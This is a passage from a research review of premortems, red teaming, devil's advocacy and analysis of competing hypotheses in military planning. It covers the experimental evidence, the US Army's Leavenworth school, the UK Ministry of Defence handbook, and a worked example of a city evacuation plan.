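In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group. This is mildly encouraging for a reviewer who works alone. But a sample this small could easily miss a real difference, and the experiment's task, resetting a password, is much simpler than evacuating a city.

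The largest set of studies comes from Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*. They ran three preregistered studies, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data, as well as a pilot. In total 2,345 people took part:

| What participants predicted or aimed for | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Results of the NBA basketball playoffs | 937 |
| Fantasy football results | 708 |
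| Reaching a personal health goal | 615 |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 |

Participants in the premortem condition imagined doing badly and gave at least two reasons why. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did not do the exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Planners often are, but a premortem would probably also lower their confidence in a sound plan, since nearly anyone can imagine a way for a plan to fail when asked to. So a commander who sees his staff's confidence drop after the exercise has learned little about whether to cancel the operation.

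### Effects on the number and kind of reasons

In the 1989 study, researchers compared a certain event with a merely possible one. The premortem's advantage in the number of reasons people give is less consistent when it is compared with another exercise about failure. At Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, some by doing a premortem and others by imagining the worst-case scenario. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the number of reasons or the number of solutions.

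In a second experiment, 82 people examined a complex plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons for failure than the worst-case exercise did. Groups also proposed more solutions than individuals. This experiment is closer to an audit than the first because the participants had not written the plan. In both experiments, the two exercises produced reasons that were spread differently across categories. This suggests that the exercises lead people to consider different kinds of problems even when the lists are equally long, so a reviewer with an hour to spare could use both.

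Gandhi and colleagues found that participants who did a premortem blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. The researchers see this as a self-serving bias and advise caution about tools that reduce one bias while increasing another.

The bias may be weaker in an auditor, who did not write the plan and has less to excuse, though Gandhi and colleagues studied people's own predictions and goals and did not test this. An outside cause such as "the neighbour closed its airspace" can also be a very useful answer. But the officers who wrote the evacuation plan might blame the neighbour and the weather while overlooking their own assumption that each aircraft can make two trips a day, which RAND's method could also miss.

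A longer list does not necessarily make people more cautious either. In *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, Jørgensen (2010) ran four experiments on estimates of the effort that software projects would need. He concluded that more work on identifying risks can sometimes make the estimates more over-optimistic and the estimators more over-confident. The experiments did not involve premortems, but they suggest measuring confidence separately from the number of reasons people list.

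Evidence from real projects is favourable but harder to interpret. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. Its team concluded that the technique was much better at drawing out risks. Unlike student experiments, these projects had real consequences. But the site already credited premortems with great improvements, and nobody had randomly assigned projects to use them or go without.

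### Effects on plans and errors

Two experiments come closer to what a commander would want to know. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, compared the premortem with brainstorming. As Collins describes the design, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the techniques. Every team received the same plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

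A panel of senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and a change to the plan had to score above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. The premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks and developed more effective changes. The scenario came from a historical case, so the panel could also check which teams had anticipated the "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events that the people in the original case had missed. The premortem teams did better at this too.

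The comparison with history is the nearest any of these experiments comes to testing Klein's word "correctly", because it matches imagined causes with real ones. However, it covers only one case, and 101 people in teams of four to six make at most 25 teams. The scoring also rewards creativity, while the risks that ruin military plans are often dull. "The fuel arrives two days late" might get full marks for plausibility and still not count because it isn't creative. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the same comparison, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which implies that it was not superior in all of them.

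Collins reports that the researchers credited the premortem with countering "deliberate ignorance" and bringing out differing views within a team. Observers recorded how often members offered ideas, built on other people's, gave a different perspective or criticised. This gives some support to the idea that the exercise makes dissent safe, although members of temporary teams in an experiment have no careers at stake.

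The other experiment is the only one in which people carried out their plans under something like military conditions. *Premortem light* (2016), a talk on the study, describes six unfamiliar field challenges for small teams from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps at Michigan Tech. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. The teams had better plans, made significantly fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach when they used the premortem, and the course took no longer overall.

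The talk reports 48 cadets, but a fuller account from the following year reports 52, and neither explains the difference. Some cadets may have joined after the talk, or the talk may have left some out. The findings point in the same direction in both accounts. The number of teams matters more than the number of cadets, and if each team had four members, there were only 12 or 13 teams.

The cadets also carried out the plans they had criticised. Klein argues that a premortem makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble once work begins, which could explain some of the drop in errors. A civilian who holds a premortem and sends the staff a list would not pass on that alertness. To gain it, the people who will fly the evacuation would have to take part, or at least read the list before they leave.

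Other results are less encouraging about what people do after imagining failure. Gandhi and colleagues let participants act, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction, but the premortem did not affect whether they did. Stingl and Geraldi (2023), in *Imagining futures*, studied 42 master's students in Denmark as they looked for risks and opportunities in a project. When the students imagined undesirable futures, they tended to engage more passively with the project and to do less to adapt the plan mentally. Looking for opportunities took more mental effort and prompted more thought about overcoming obstacles. The study did not test the premortem, but it suggests that Klein's fifth step, revising the plan, will not happen by itself.

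The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also expected modest changes. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes his guess that a premortem on a plan close to adoption would generally lead people to adjust the plan in ways everyone would recognise as beneficial, but not to abandon it. If he was right, a staff should not rely on the exercise to stop a plan that depends on a false assumption.

Teams may benefit from discussing a plan even if they don't imagine that it has failed. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses five set questions about its expectations, the results it wants, what could help, what could get in the way, and what it will do. They asked 119 teams of three to solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time, and their results suggest that teams that held the discussion first performed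 and communicated better than teams that did not. The experiment had no premortem group, so it can't show which exercise works better, but it raises the possibility that some of the premortem's benefit comes from making a team stop and talk about its plan. The cadets' usual evaluation partly controlled for this, because they were already supposed to review each plan before they carried it out.

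## How do the US Army and the UK Ministry of Defence teach red teaming?

The US Army and the UK Ministry of Defence have taught many exercises as red teaming, including the premortem. The Army trained specialists at a school in Kansas, some of them for three months. The ministry has relied more on a handbook, and it wrote the latest edition for anyone in government with a problem to solve. Both efforts were partly a response to the Iraq war, which officials in both countries came to see as badly planned.

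### The school at Fort Leavenworth

The Army set up the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth after quick victories in Afghanistan and Iraq had turned into long wars. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, which covers the US military, a Pentagon team studying those wars found that rigid preconceptions and groupthink had kept commanders from adapting to low-tech insurgents. Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts in order to stay in agreement. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) lists planning failures in Iraq, including overestimating the Iraqi security forces, underestimating sectarian violence, and failing to foresee that removing members of Saddam Hussein's party from public life could feed an insurgency.

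Sources disagree about when the school began. Gerber and Coffee or Die Magazine give 2004, but the U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006. The Army article also credits the school with seven years of work on these problems, which fits 2006 better. It does not explain the difference, but the Army may have decided to create the school in 2004 and begun teaching in 2006.

Bryce Hoffman, a business author who attended the school in 2015, writes in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) that its name was meant to hide its real purpose from adversaries. If so, the secrecy did not last, since the Army was describing the school's work on its public website by 2014. The name also fitted part of the curriculum, because the Army wanted students to escape the influence of Western military thought.

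The school took officers from all the services and people from other government agencies and allied forces. Hoffman says he was the only civilian from outside government ever to graduate from its course for red team leaders. His classmates were 11 Army officers, mostly majors with several combat tours, and an Air Force intelligence officer. Their instructor was a retired colonel who had planned the invasion of Iraq. The three-month course included dozens of books on strategy, psychology and business. Gerber graduated from one of the school's shorter courses.

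### The four subjects

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies built its curriculum on four subjects:

- Applied critical thinking, which means testing the evidence and logic behind a claim.
- Cultural empathy, or working out how people from another culture see a situation, whether or not one agrees with them.
- Self-awareness and reflection, through which an officer learns how his own experience affects what he finds plausible.
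- Groupthink mitigation, which covers ways of getting doubts into the open before a group settles on an answer.

Instructors adapted each class to the students' topic and the time available, and students spent much of the class practising the techniques. The school's premise, adapted from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, was that people fail gradually, by making many small decisions that are each "close enough" but whose errors add up.

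The evacuation plan shows how this can happen. The planned eight full flights a day would finish the airlift on the ninth of its ten days. It would still finish on the ninth day if every flight left with five empty seats, and on the tenth if the crews instead lost one flight a day to delays. Either shortfall alone looks tolerable, but if both occur, the airlift moves 595 people a day and leaves 50 in the city after ten days.

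### Techniques taught in both countries

Hoffman names premortem analysis, devil's advocacy and alternative futures analysis as techniques he practised at Leavenworth. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) contains steps for all three.

In devil's advocacy, after the planners finish a draft, one person argues that the plan will fail and explains why. The ministry recommends choosing someone who had little part in writing the plan, and giving the role to someone else for the next plan or stage. In the evacuation case, the advocate might argue that the airlift will fail because soldiers cannot search and seat 90 frightened people quickly enough for a second trip. The planners would then have to show how long boarding takes. The ministry warns that a token exercise can do harm, because planners may become more confident in a plan that nobody has seriously tested.

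Like Klein's, the British premortem begins by assuming that the plan has failed spectacularly, but the team does more than list reasons. It defines what the failure looks like and names its immediate causes, usually two to six. It then works backwards from each cause until it reaches an action or decision in the plan. Suppose 2,000 people are still in the city on the eleventh day because too few aircraft flew. The crews had reached their flying-hour limit, and there were no relief crews because the staff had decided to send one crew per aircraft, a decision they can still change.

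This stopping rule may correct a weakness of premortems. Gandhi and colleagues found that people doing them blamed imagined failures on things outside their control. A British team that gets to "the neighbour closed its airspace" has to keep going until it reaches something the planners chose, such as relying on a single route. Nobody seems to have tested whether the rule has this effect.

Alternative futures analysis suits situations with a great deal of uncertainty. The team:

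1. states the question, for example what conditions around the city will be like in a week;
2. lists the factors that could affect the answer;
3. chooses the two most critical, preferably by anonymous vote so that rank does not decide the matter;
4. turns each factor into a scale with a defined condition at either end;
5. crosses the two scales to make four futures; and
6. describes each future, how it came about and what it would mean for the plan.

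For the evacuation, the two factors might be the runway and the neighbour's airspace, each open or closed. If both are open, the airlift goes as planned. If only the airspace closes, the aircraft take the long route and finish a week late. If the runway closes, nobody can fly out and the ferries have to carry the evacuees, whether or not the airspace is open. The staff therefore needs three plans for the four futures. The team can then turn the account of how each future came about into signposts.

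Unlike RAND's method, this exercise covers the expected future and always includes a case where two things go wrong together. But it handles only two factors at once. A plan with ten important factors has 45 possible pairs, so the pair the team chooses in the third step largely determines what it will find.

### Where red teams fit in US joint planning

Red teaming entered joint doctrine after the Army adopted it. Gerber reports that Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, and later the main text and an appendix of Joint Publication 5-0, encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review. Doctrine leaves the final decision to the commander's judgement, so a commander could also choose not to use a red team.

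By 2012, many combatant commands had red teams in their own headquarters. In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the red team at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East. The team's task was to expose flawed logic before it became part of the command's war plans. A team inside the headquarters can start during mission analysis and catch a doubtful assumption before every course of action depends on it, which a reviewer who sees only the finished plan cannot do.

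Early access did not guarantee that plans would change. In 2013, Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Gerber's team challenged both assumptions. The planners acknowledged that they might be wrong, but could not easily develop a formal contingency plan without an explicit order. They also had no incentive to complicate their work and were not required to show decision-makers the alternatives. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

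Gerber chose these two examples from her own team's work and does not say how often the team raised doubts that proved unfounded. The examples are better evidence of how a headquarters can hear a challenge without acting on it than of how often the team was right. She recommends a rule like the one US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, which requires analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they rejected them. Under her proposal, red teams would have to present their findings to the commander, and planners who rejected a finding would have to write down their reasons.

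### The closure, and what training remains

In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, announced that the Army would stop funding the school from 1 October 2021 and spend its $2.5 million on other priorities. He said this would leave the Army and the wider Department of Defense unable to train red teamers. Red Team Thinking reports that the Marine Corps had closed its own red teaming school at Quantico, Virginia, a couple of years earlier.

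Hoffman blamed the closure on President Trump's diversion of Pentagon money to a border wall and on what he saw as the administration's dislike of critical thinking. He had strong feelings about his old school, and his company sells red team training. Coffee or Die Magazine described the closure as one of several cuts to programmes that had grown out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, as the services turned towards Russia and China. In the same month, the Pentagon awarded a Texas university up to $20 million a year, eight times the school's budget, to run a research consortium on hypersonic weapons. The shift towards Russia and China seems the more convincing explanation because it also accounts for the other cuts. It is a weaker justification for the closure, because assumptions matter just as much in planning against those countries.

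The Army closed the school in 2021 without naming a successor. According to Gerber, what remained of red team education as of January 2026 was spread across the services' schools and online modules. Many commands had kept "red cells", which imitate the adversary, but had given up the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning. Companies such as Hoffman's also offer courses, and he says his has trained staff at Army Futures Command and Strategic Command.

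Gerber would give every new planner some training in testing assumptions, perhaps as little as two hours, and senior planners more. She does not propose reopening the school. Commands that constantly revise plans for a major war, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, would have permanent red teams. Others could bring in outside reviewers for major exercises or updates. She would also use forecasts to trigger a review when events start to diverge from an assumption, much as RAND's planners would use signposts.

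### Three editions of the British guidance

The UK Ministry of Defence published the first edition of its *Red Teaming Handbook* in February 2010 and the second edition, the *Red Teaming Guide*, in January 2013. The *Guide* concentrated on independent red teams that help someone else make a decision. NATO drew heavily on it for its own version of red teaming, which it calls alternative analysis.

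The third edition, of June 2021, shifted the emphasis to a "red team mindset", in which individuals and ordinary teams use quick versions of the techniques in their daily work. The ministry still considered outside teams very effective, but it had found that they take time to assemble and that there are often too few people and too little money to form one. Events could also move faster than a formal team could work. The ministry also cites the Chilcot Inquiry, which reported in 2016 that British planning and preparation for the Iraq war had been "wholly inadequate". The ministry argues that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis, though nobody can know whether ministers would have listened.

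After an introduction, the handbook has two main parts. One is for anyone who solves problems or makes decisions at any level. The other is for organisations considering a formal red team, permanent or temporary, and its exercises can take several hours. Both parts follow the same four phases of a decision:

| Phase | Quick techniques for anyone | Longer techniques for a red team |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice; issue redefinition | Quality of information check; assumptions review; stakeholder mapping |
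| Sense-making | What-if analysis; structured self-critique | Argument mapping; analysis of competing hypotheses |
| Decision-taking | High impact, low probability analysis; assumptions check; brainstorming; mindguarding | Cone of plausibility; alternative futures analysis |
| Planning | Devil's advocacy; outside-in view | Premortem; red cells |

The ministry pairs each quick technique with a common error. For example, a junior officer who knows that the airfield floods may keep quiet once a colonel has called it ideal. To prevent this, everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior people speak last. "Mindguarding" is a set of precautions against groupthink, such as having the leader stay away from some meetings.

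In a quality of information check, the reviewer lists the sources behind a plan, confirms that the planners quoted them accurately, and asks whether they are credible, varied and sufficient for the conclusions. The handbook's own historical examples contain errors. It dates the attack on the World Trade Center to 9 September 2001 instead of 11 September, and names Jordan instead of Syria as Egypt's partner in the 1973 attack on Israel. These mistakes do not affect the techniques, but they are a reason to check the historical examples before repeating them.

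### Checking the assumptions in a plan

The UK Ministry of Defence offers a short assumptions check and a longer assumptions review. Both start from a written description of the situation or the plan. The reader first highlights the stated assumptions, then looks for unstated ones, using phrases such as "typically", "generally", "experience has shown" and "would have to be" as clues.

In the short version, the reader asks two questions about each assumption: how valid it is, and what happens if it is invalid. The longer review has eight:

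- How confident are we in this assumption?
- What evidence supports that confidence?
- Could it have been true in the past but not this time?
- Is it sensitive to time?
- In what circumstances might it be invalid, and could they arise?
- What would the impact be if it were invalid?
- How would the plan have to change?
- Does this raise any new issues?

Finally, the reviewer rates each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. Planners monitor or investigate the caveated ones. They thoroughly re-examine the unsupported ones and adjust the plan to limit the damage.

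Suppose the evacuation plan contains this passage: "We assume that the rebels will not reach the airfield within ten days. Experience has shown that the neighbouring state opens its airspace to relief flights. Crews typically complete two round trips a day. The runway would have to be in good repair, and engineers have inspected it." A review might produce the following results:

| Assumption | Clue in the text | What the reviewer finds | Rating |
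|---|---|---|---|
| The rebels will stay away for ten days | "We assume" | A recent intelligence estimate agrees, but the front is moving | Caveated |
| The neighbour will open its airspace | "Experience has shown" | It did so after an earthquake, never during a war | Unsupported |
| Each aircraft will make two trips a day | "Typically" | Crews managed this with trained troops as passengers, not families | Caveated |
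| The runway is in good repair | "Would have to be" | Engineers inspected it yesterday | Supported |

The third question is the most useful here. The neighbour's consent looked safe because of past cooperation after an earthquake, and the reviewer has to ask whether a war is the same kind of case. The ministry designed the short check to catch past experience applied to the wrong situation. A reviewer can search for the check's clue words along with "will" and "must", the two suggested in the summary of Dewar's book.

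The ratings describe how good the evidence for an assumption is, but not how much depends on the assumption. The ministry regards a supported assumption as proven and of no particular concern. In this example, however, one shell could wreck the runway an hour after the inspection and stop the airlift. An unsupported assumption about the weather at the border could matter far less than a well-supported one about the runway. The reviewer should therefore record the answers on timing and impact next to each rating.

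### Testing the logic and the other side's view

Planners can make sound assumptions and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In argument mapping, the team writes each conclusion, deduction, factual statement and assumption on a separate slip of paper and arranges the slips to show which supports which. The team starts with the main conclusion and works backwards.

In the evacuation plan, the main conclusion is that everyone will be out by the ninth day. That depends on the deduction that the aircraft can move 720 people a day. The deduction depends on a fact, the number of seats, and an assumption, two trips a day. The team then marks unfounded assumptions, misread evidence and deductions that do not follow, and traces how each flaw affects the rest of the map. It also looks for "orphans", the slips that connect to nothing. The slip about the interpreters bound for the land border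 would be an orphan, since no part of the argument for the airlift depends on them.

Stakeholder mapping comes closest to the cultural empathy that the Leavenworth school taught. The team lists everyone who could affect the plan or whom the plan could affect. It places each of them on a chart according to how important they are and how far they support the plan, and it pays most attention to the important ones. The neighbouring state would probably be a potential blocker, with high importance and low support. The team then compares four views:

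- How do we see ourselves? We are rescuing civilians.
- How does the neighbour see itself? It is a small neutral country trying to stay out of a war.
- How do we see the neighbour? It is a friendly government that has helped before.
- How does the neighbour see us? We are a foreign military whose flights could provoke the rebels.

In the last step, the team writes down whom it wants to influence, what concern it needs to address and what it will do about it. To win over the neighbour, for example, it might try to ease that country's fear of reprisals by letting its officials inspect every aircraft. A team that knows nothing about the neighbouring country can still fill in the four views, but it may be inventing two of them. The ministry considers expertise on the adversary critically important for red cells, which adopt the adversary's perspective.

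### What a formal red team needs

A red team needs a sponsor who gives it a question, a scope and the authority to work. The sponsor must also be ready to accept the findings and act on them. Otherwise the exercise is only for show. Gerber cites a 2024 Data & Society study which observed that organisations often use red teaming this way. A sponsor who already dislikes a plan can also misuse a red team by choosing it to do a "hatchet job" on the plan.

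The ministry prefers to form a new team for each project rather than keep a standing one. A team can have between two and 20 members, but the ministry considers six ideal. The range of ideas narrows with fewer than four members, and individuals contribute less with more than eight. The ministry wants subject experts to examine the technical side of the plan and intelligent people who do not know the subject to bring a fresh view. It does not suggest that these outsiders could replace the experts, and it warns that planners may dismiss a team whose members seem insufficiently expert.

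The team leader has to get members the information they need, choose suitable techniques and deal with planners who may resent the scrutiny. The ministry advises red teamers to be humble and keep their criticism fair and impersonal, but not to avoid hard truths. Members also need to feel safe disagreeing with one another, or the red team may develop a groupthink of its own.

### The British challenge office

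While the handbook moved away from formal teams, ministers set up a permanent office that would organise them. The Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge was created in 2021 to advise the Defence Secretary independently. Net assessment means comparing one's own long-term strengths and weaknesses with those of rivals, and "challenge" includes red teaming and wargaming.

In May 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence named the Oxford academic Rob Johnson as head of its new Office of Net Assessment and Challenge (*Announcement of new Director appointed to the Secretary of State's Office*). The office was to have about 25 people, draw on outside experts and test strategies before they were carried out. It also absorbed a directorate that had assessed British combat power for ministers since 1995. By September 2023 it had 20 civilian and ten military staff, according to *Office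 of Net Assessment and Challenge*, a written answer to Parliament by the then Defence Secretary (Shapps, 2023).

The UK Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), an article on the office's work, reports almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years and dozens of informal ones. Some were rapid exercises to support decisions on subjects such as Ukraine. The office also invited people across defence to submit papers challenging current thinking, and it helped pay for a training pack with the Foreign Office. These figures do not show how often a minister changed a decision because of the office's work.

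The office had about 30 staff in July 2025, and the government had no plans to abolish it, according to *Ministry of Defence*, a minister's written answer (Pollard, 2025). The ministry had appointed Malcolm Chalmers as strategic adviser to the Defence Secretary and head of review and challenge. He would oversee the office and set its tasks but would not be its line manager. Pollard said in another answer that Chalmers was not a direct replacement for the office's director but would have many of the same responsibilities.

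*Give Process a Chance* (Lester, 2026), a commentary by a retired air vice-marshal, calls the office a useful attempt to strengthen strategic thinking. Lester argues that the office alone could not fix the ministry's deeper problems, such as divided authority and slow decisions. Gerber saw a similar problem at Central Command, where good questions made little difference because the organisation had no way of acting on the answers.

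### How the two approaches differ

In 2014 the U.S. Army described red teaming as an independent capability that highly trained people provide to a commander. In practice, Central Command's team worked for the same commander as the planners it criticised. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers to form red teams from outsiders with no stake in the plan. But it now promotes a mindset in which planners examine their own work, even though its official definition of red teaming requires "independent application" of the techniques. A planner who checks his own assumptions may catch some errors, but his check is not an audit in the sense used here because he is not independent.

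An in-house US team was close to the commander, but planners could keep its findings from reaching him. The British handbook requires a sponsor who is prepared to act, which is meant to prevent this. The challenge office advises the Defence Secretary, which helps with national strategy but does little for a brigade commander who needs next week's plan reviewed.

Both countries want red teaming to begin early. Gerber would require a review of assumptions each time planners update a plan, and the UK ministry recommends using the techniques throughout a project. The quick British techniques fit more easily into a short planning cycle. A brigade could run the two-question assumptions check on the evacuation plan over lunch, whereas mapping the plan's whole argument might take an afternoon.

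The two programmes differ most in training. Leavenworth gave a small number of people, nearly all of them officers or officials, up to three months of supervised practice. The British handbook is free online, and the ministry considers it equally suitable for civilians and the military. A civilian without access to the current US joint publications can therefore still learn a complete set of red teaming techniques. Reading about them may not be enough, because the Leavenworth school believed that proficiency comes only from hands-on use. A newcomer would do well to practise on a few old plans whose outcomes are known.

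## Does a red team or a devil's advocate improve decisions?

Fort Leavenworth and the UK Ministry of Defence both taught devil's advocacy based on experience, and neither had tested whether it improved plans. Psychologists and management researchers have tested this, though seldom with soldiers. They have mostly studied small groups in which someone must attack a proposal, and intelligence analysts who follow a set technique.

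### Structured conflict against consensus

In the 1980s, researchers compared three ways for a group to reach a strategic decision. In devil's advocacy, part of the group makes a recommendation and the rest attack it without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also build a rival recommendation on opposite assumptions. In the evacuation case, they would have to assume that the neighbour's airspace is closed and work out how to move 6,000 people by sea. In the consensus approach, everyone talks until they agree.

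Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a laboratory. Groups using either of the first two methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again, which matters to a commander who has to hold a staff together for months.

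Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to compare each group's work with the average quality of what its members produced individually. The groups that argued did significantly better than that average, but the consensus groups did not. The explanation seems to be that people who simply talk until they agree can waste what their best-informed members know.

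In a meta-analysis of the laboratory studies, Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's advice alone, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. Later experiments did not settle which method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. This time devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though those groups took longer to write their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry left the players' companies in the best long-term position, and participants liked it best, which contradicts the 1986 finding on satisfaction.

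This suggests that staffs usually make better decisions with organised criticism than without it. The choice between the two methods probably matters less than whether the critics have time to prepare.

### A critic who means it

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that people discount a critic who is only playing a part. She describes her first test in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. The researchers had written every message that appeared to come from the other participants.

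One experiment compared three conditions. In the first, all the other members appeared to agree. In the second, one member argued for a high sum and seemed to believe it. In the third, participants read the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

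The advocate might have failed because nobody knew what she really thought. To test this, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to disagree with her assigned position, one known to agree with it, and one whose view was unknown. Each group discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The advocate known to agree with her position did no better than the other two advocates, although she used the same words as the sincere dissenter.

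This supports the UK ministry's warning that a token exercise can make planners more confident in an untested plan. But Nemeth and her colleagues measured thoughts and solutions, not whether the groups' decisions were right. The scripts also kept the devil's advocate from answering objections or pressing a point, which a good advocate would do.

Other researchers have created sincere dissent by grouping people who already disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey asked 201 employees and managers which option they preferred, then put them into groups of three that either agreed or were split. Real disagreement did more than an appointed devil's advocate to prevent groups from seeking information that supported what they already favoured. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined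 to keep putting money into a losing option when their members disagreed at the outset and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may therefore work best when it gives someone who already has doubts permission to speak.

A commander could easily apply this by asking each officer, before any discussion, whether to use aircraft or ferries, and then choosing critics from those who prefer ferries. If everyone prefers aircraft, he may have to look outside the staff. The Catholic Church did something similar after it abolished its official devil's advocate in 1983. It invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint, but after hearing his argument decided that it was irrelevant.

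In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth also sees promise in a practice at an investment firm. After the firm decides to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a paper on why the decision is wrong and then has to defend the paper under questioning. She considers this close to real dissent because the writer has to take the possibility of error seriously.

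A red team falls between the two kinds of critic. A sponsor assigns it to look for faults, as with a devil's advocate, but its members can reach their own conclusion. Planners have more reason to believe the team's criticism if it is also free to report that a plan is sound.

### Trials of a technique for intelligence analysts

Much of the research on structured techniques concerns analysis of competing hypotheses, which the UK ministry includes among its longer red team exercises. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. An analyst:

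1. lists the possible explanations or outcomes as the columns of a table and the evidence as the rows;
2. marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis;
3. removes evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart;
4. chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it; and
5. checks how far the answer depends on a few items, and lists future events that would confirm or overturn it.

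Suppose an analyst is weighing three hypotheses: the neighbour will open its airspace, it will refuse, or it will open it and then close it under rebel pressure. A friendly statement from the neighbour's foreign minister fits all three, so the analyst should discard it. A new rebel threat against the neighbour's airports counts against the first hypothesis.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose half of them to receive a half-day of training in the technique and told them to use it. All 50 then had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence such as the language he spoke. The researchers supplied the probabilities, so the question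 had a correct answer. The man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

| What the analysts did | Trained | Untrained | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% | 0.30 |
| Considered which evidence told the tribes apart | 80% | 32% | 0.48 |
| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was | 60% | 4% | 0.60 |
| Used the size of each tribe | 12% | 52% | −0.43 |
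| Scored the evidence consistently | 4% | 44% | −0.50 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% | −0.42 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% | 0.03 |

The effect size is phi, which is zero when training makes no difference and conventionally counts as medium at 0.3 and large at 0.5. A minus sign means the trained analysts did worse. The untrained analysts' figures for consistent scoring and matching conclusions come from only nine and 16 people respectively, because the researchers could not judge the rest.

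Training made the analysts more thorough but not more accurate. One reason is that Heuer's technique has no step for base rates, which are how common each possibility is before considering the evidence. The Conda tribe made up 30 per cent of the population and the Acanda only 5 per cent. Their final probabilities were 46 per cent and 8 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, each tribe's final probability is proportional to its share of the population multiplied by how well the evidence fits it. Dividing the final probabilities by the population shares gives about 1.5 for the Conda and 1.6 for the Acanda. The evidence therefore fitted both tribes about equally well, so an analyst who ignored their sizes had little basis for choosing the right one.

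Only five of the 25 analysts followed Heuer's prescription to rely solely on inconsistent evidence, and most weighed evidence for and against. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave after the task. The trained group's estimates were less coherent and showed some signs of being less accurate.

Real intelligence problems are much messier, but Dhami and her colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. Their argument is persuasive for weighing evidence but less so for thinking of possibilities, since the researchers supplied all four hypotheses. Someone auditing a plan is often looking for a possibility that nobody has listed.

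Other trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses were little more encouraging. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested the technique with 24 people in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*. It reduced bias only among those with no experience of analysis; the experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either instruction in the technique or general information about bias. Both groups looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of those who learned the technique said they had used its table.

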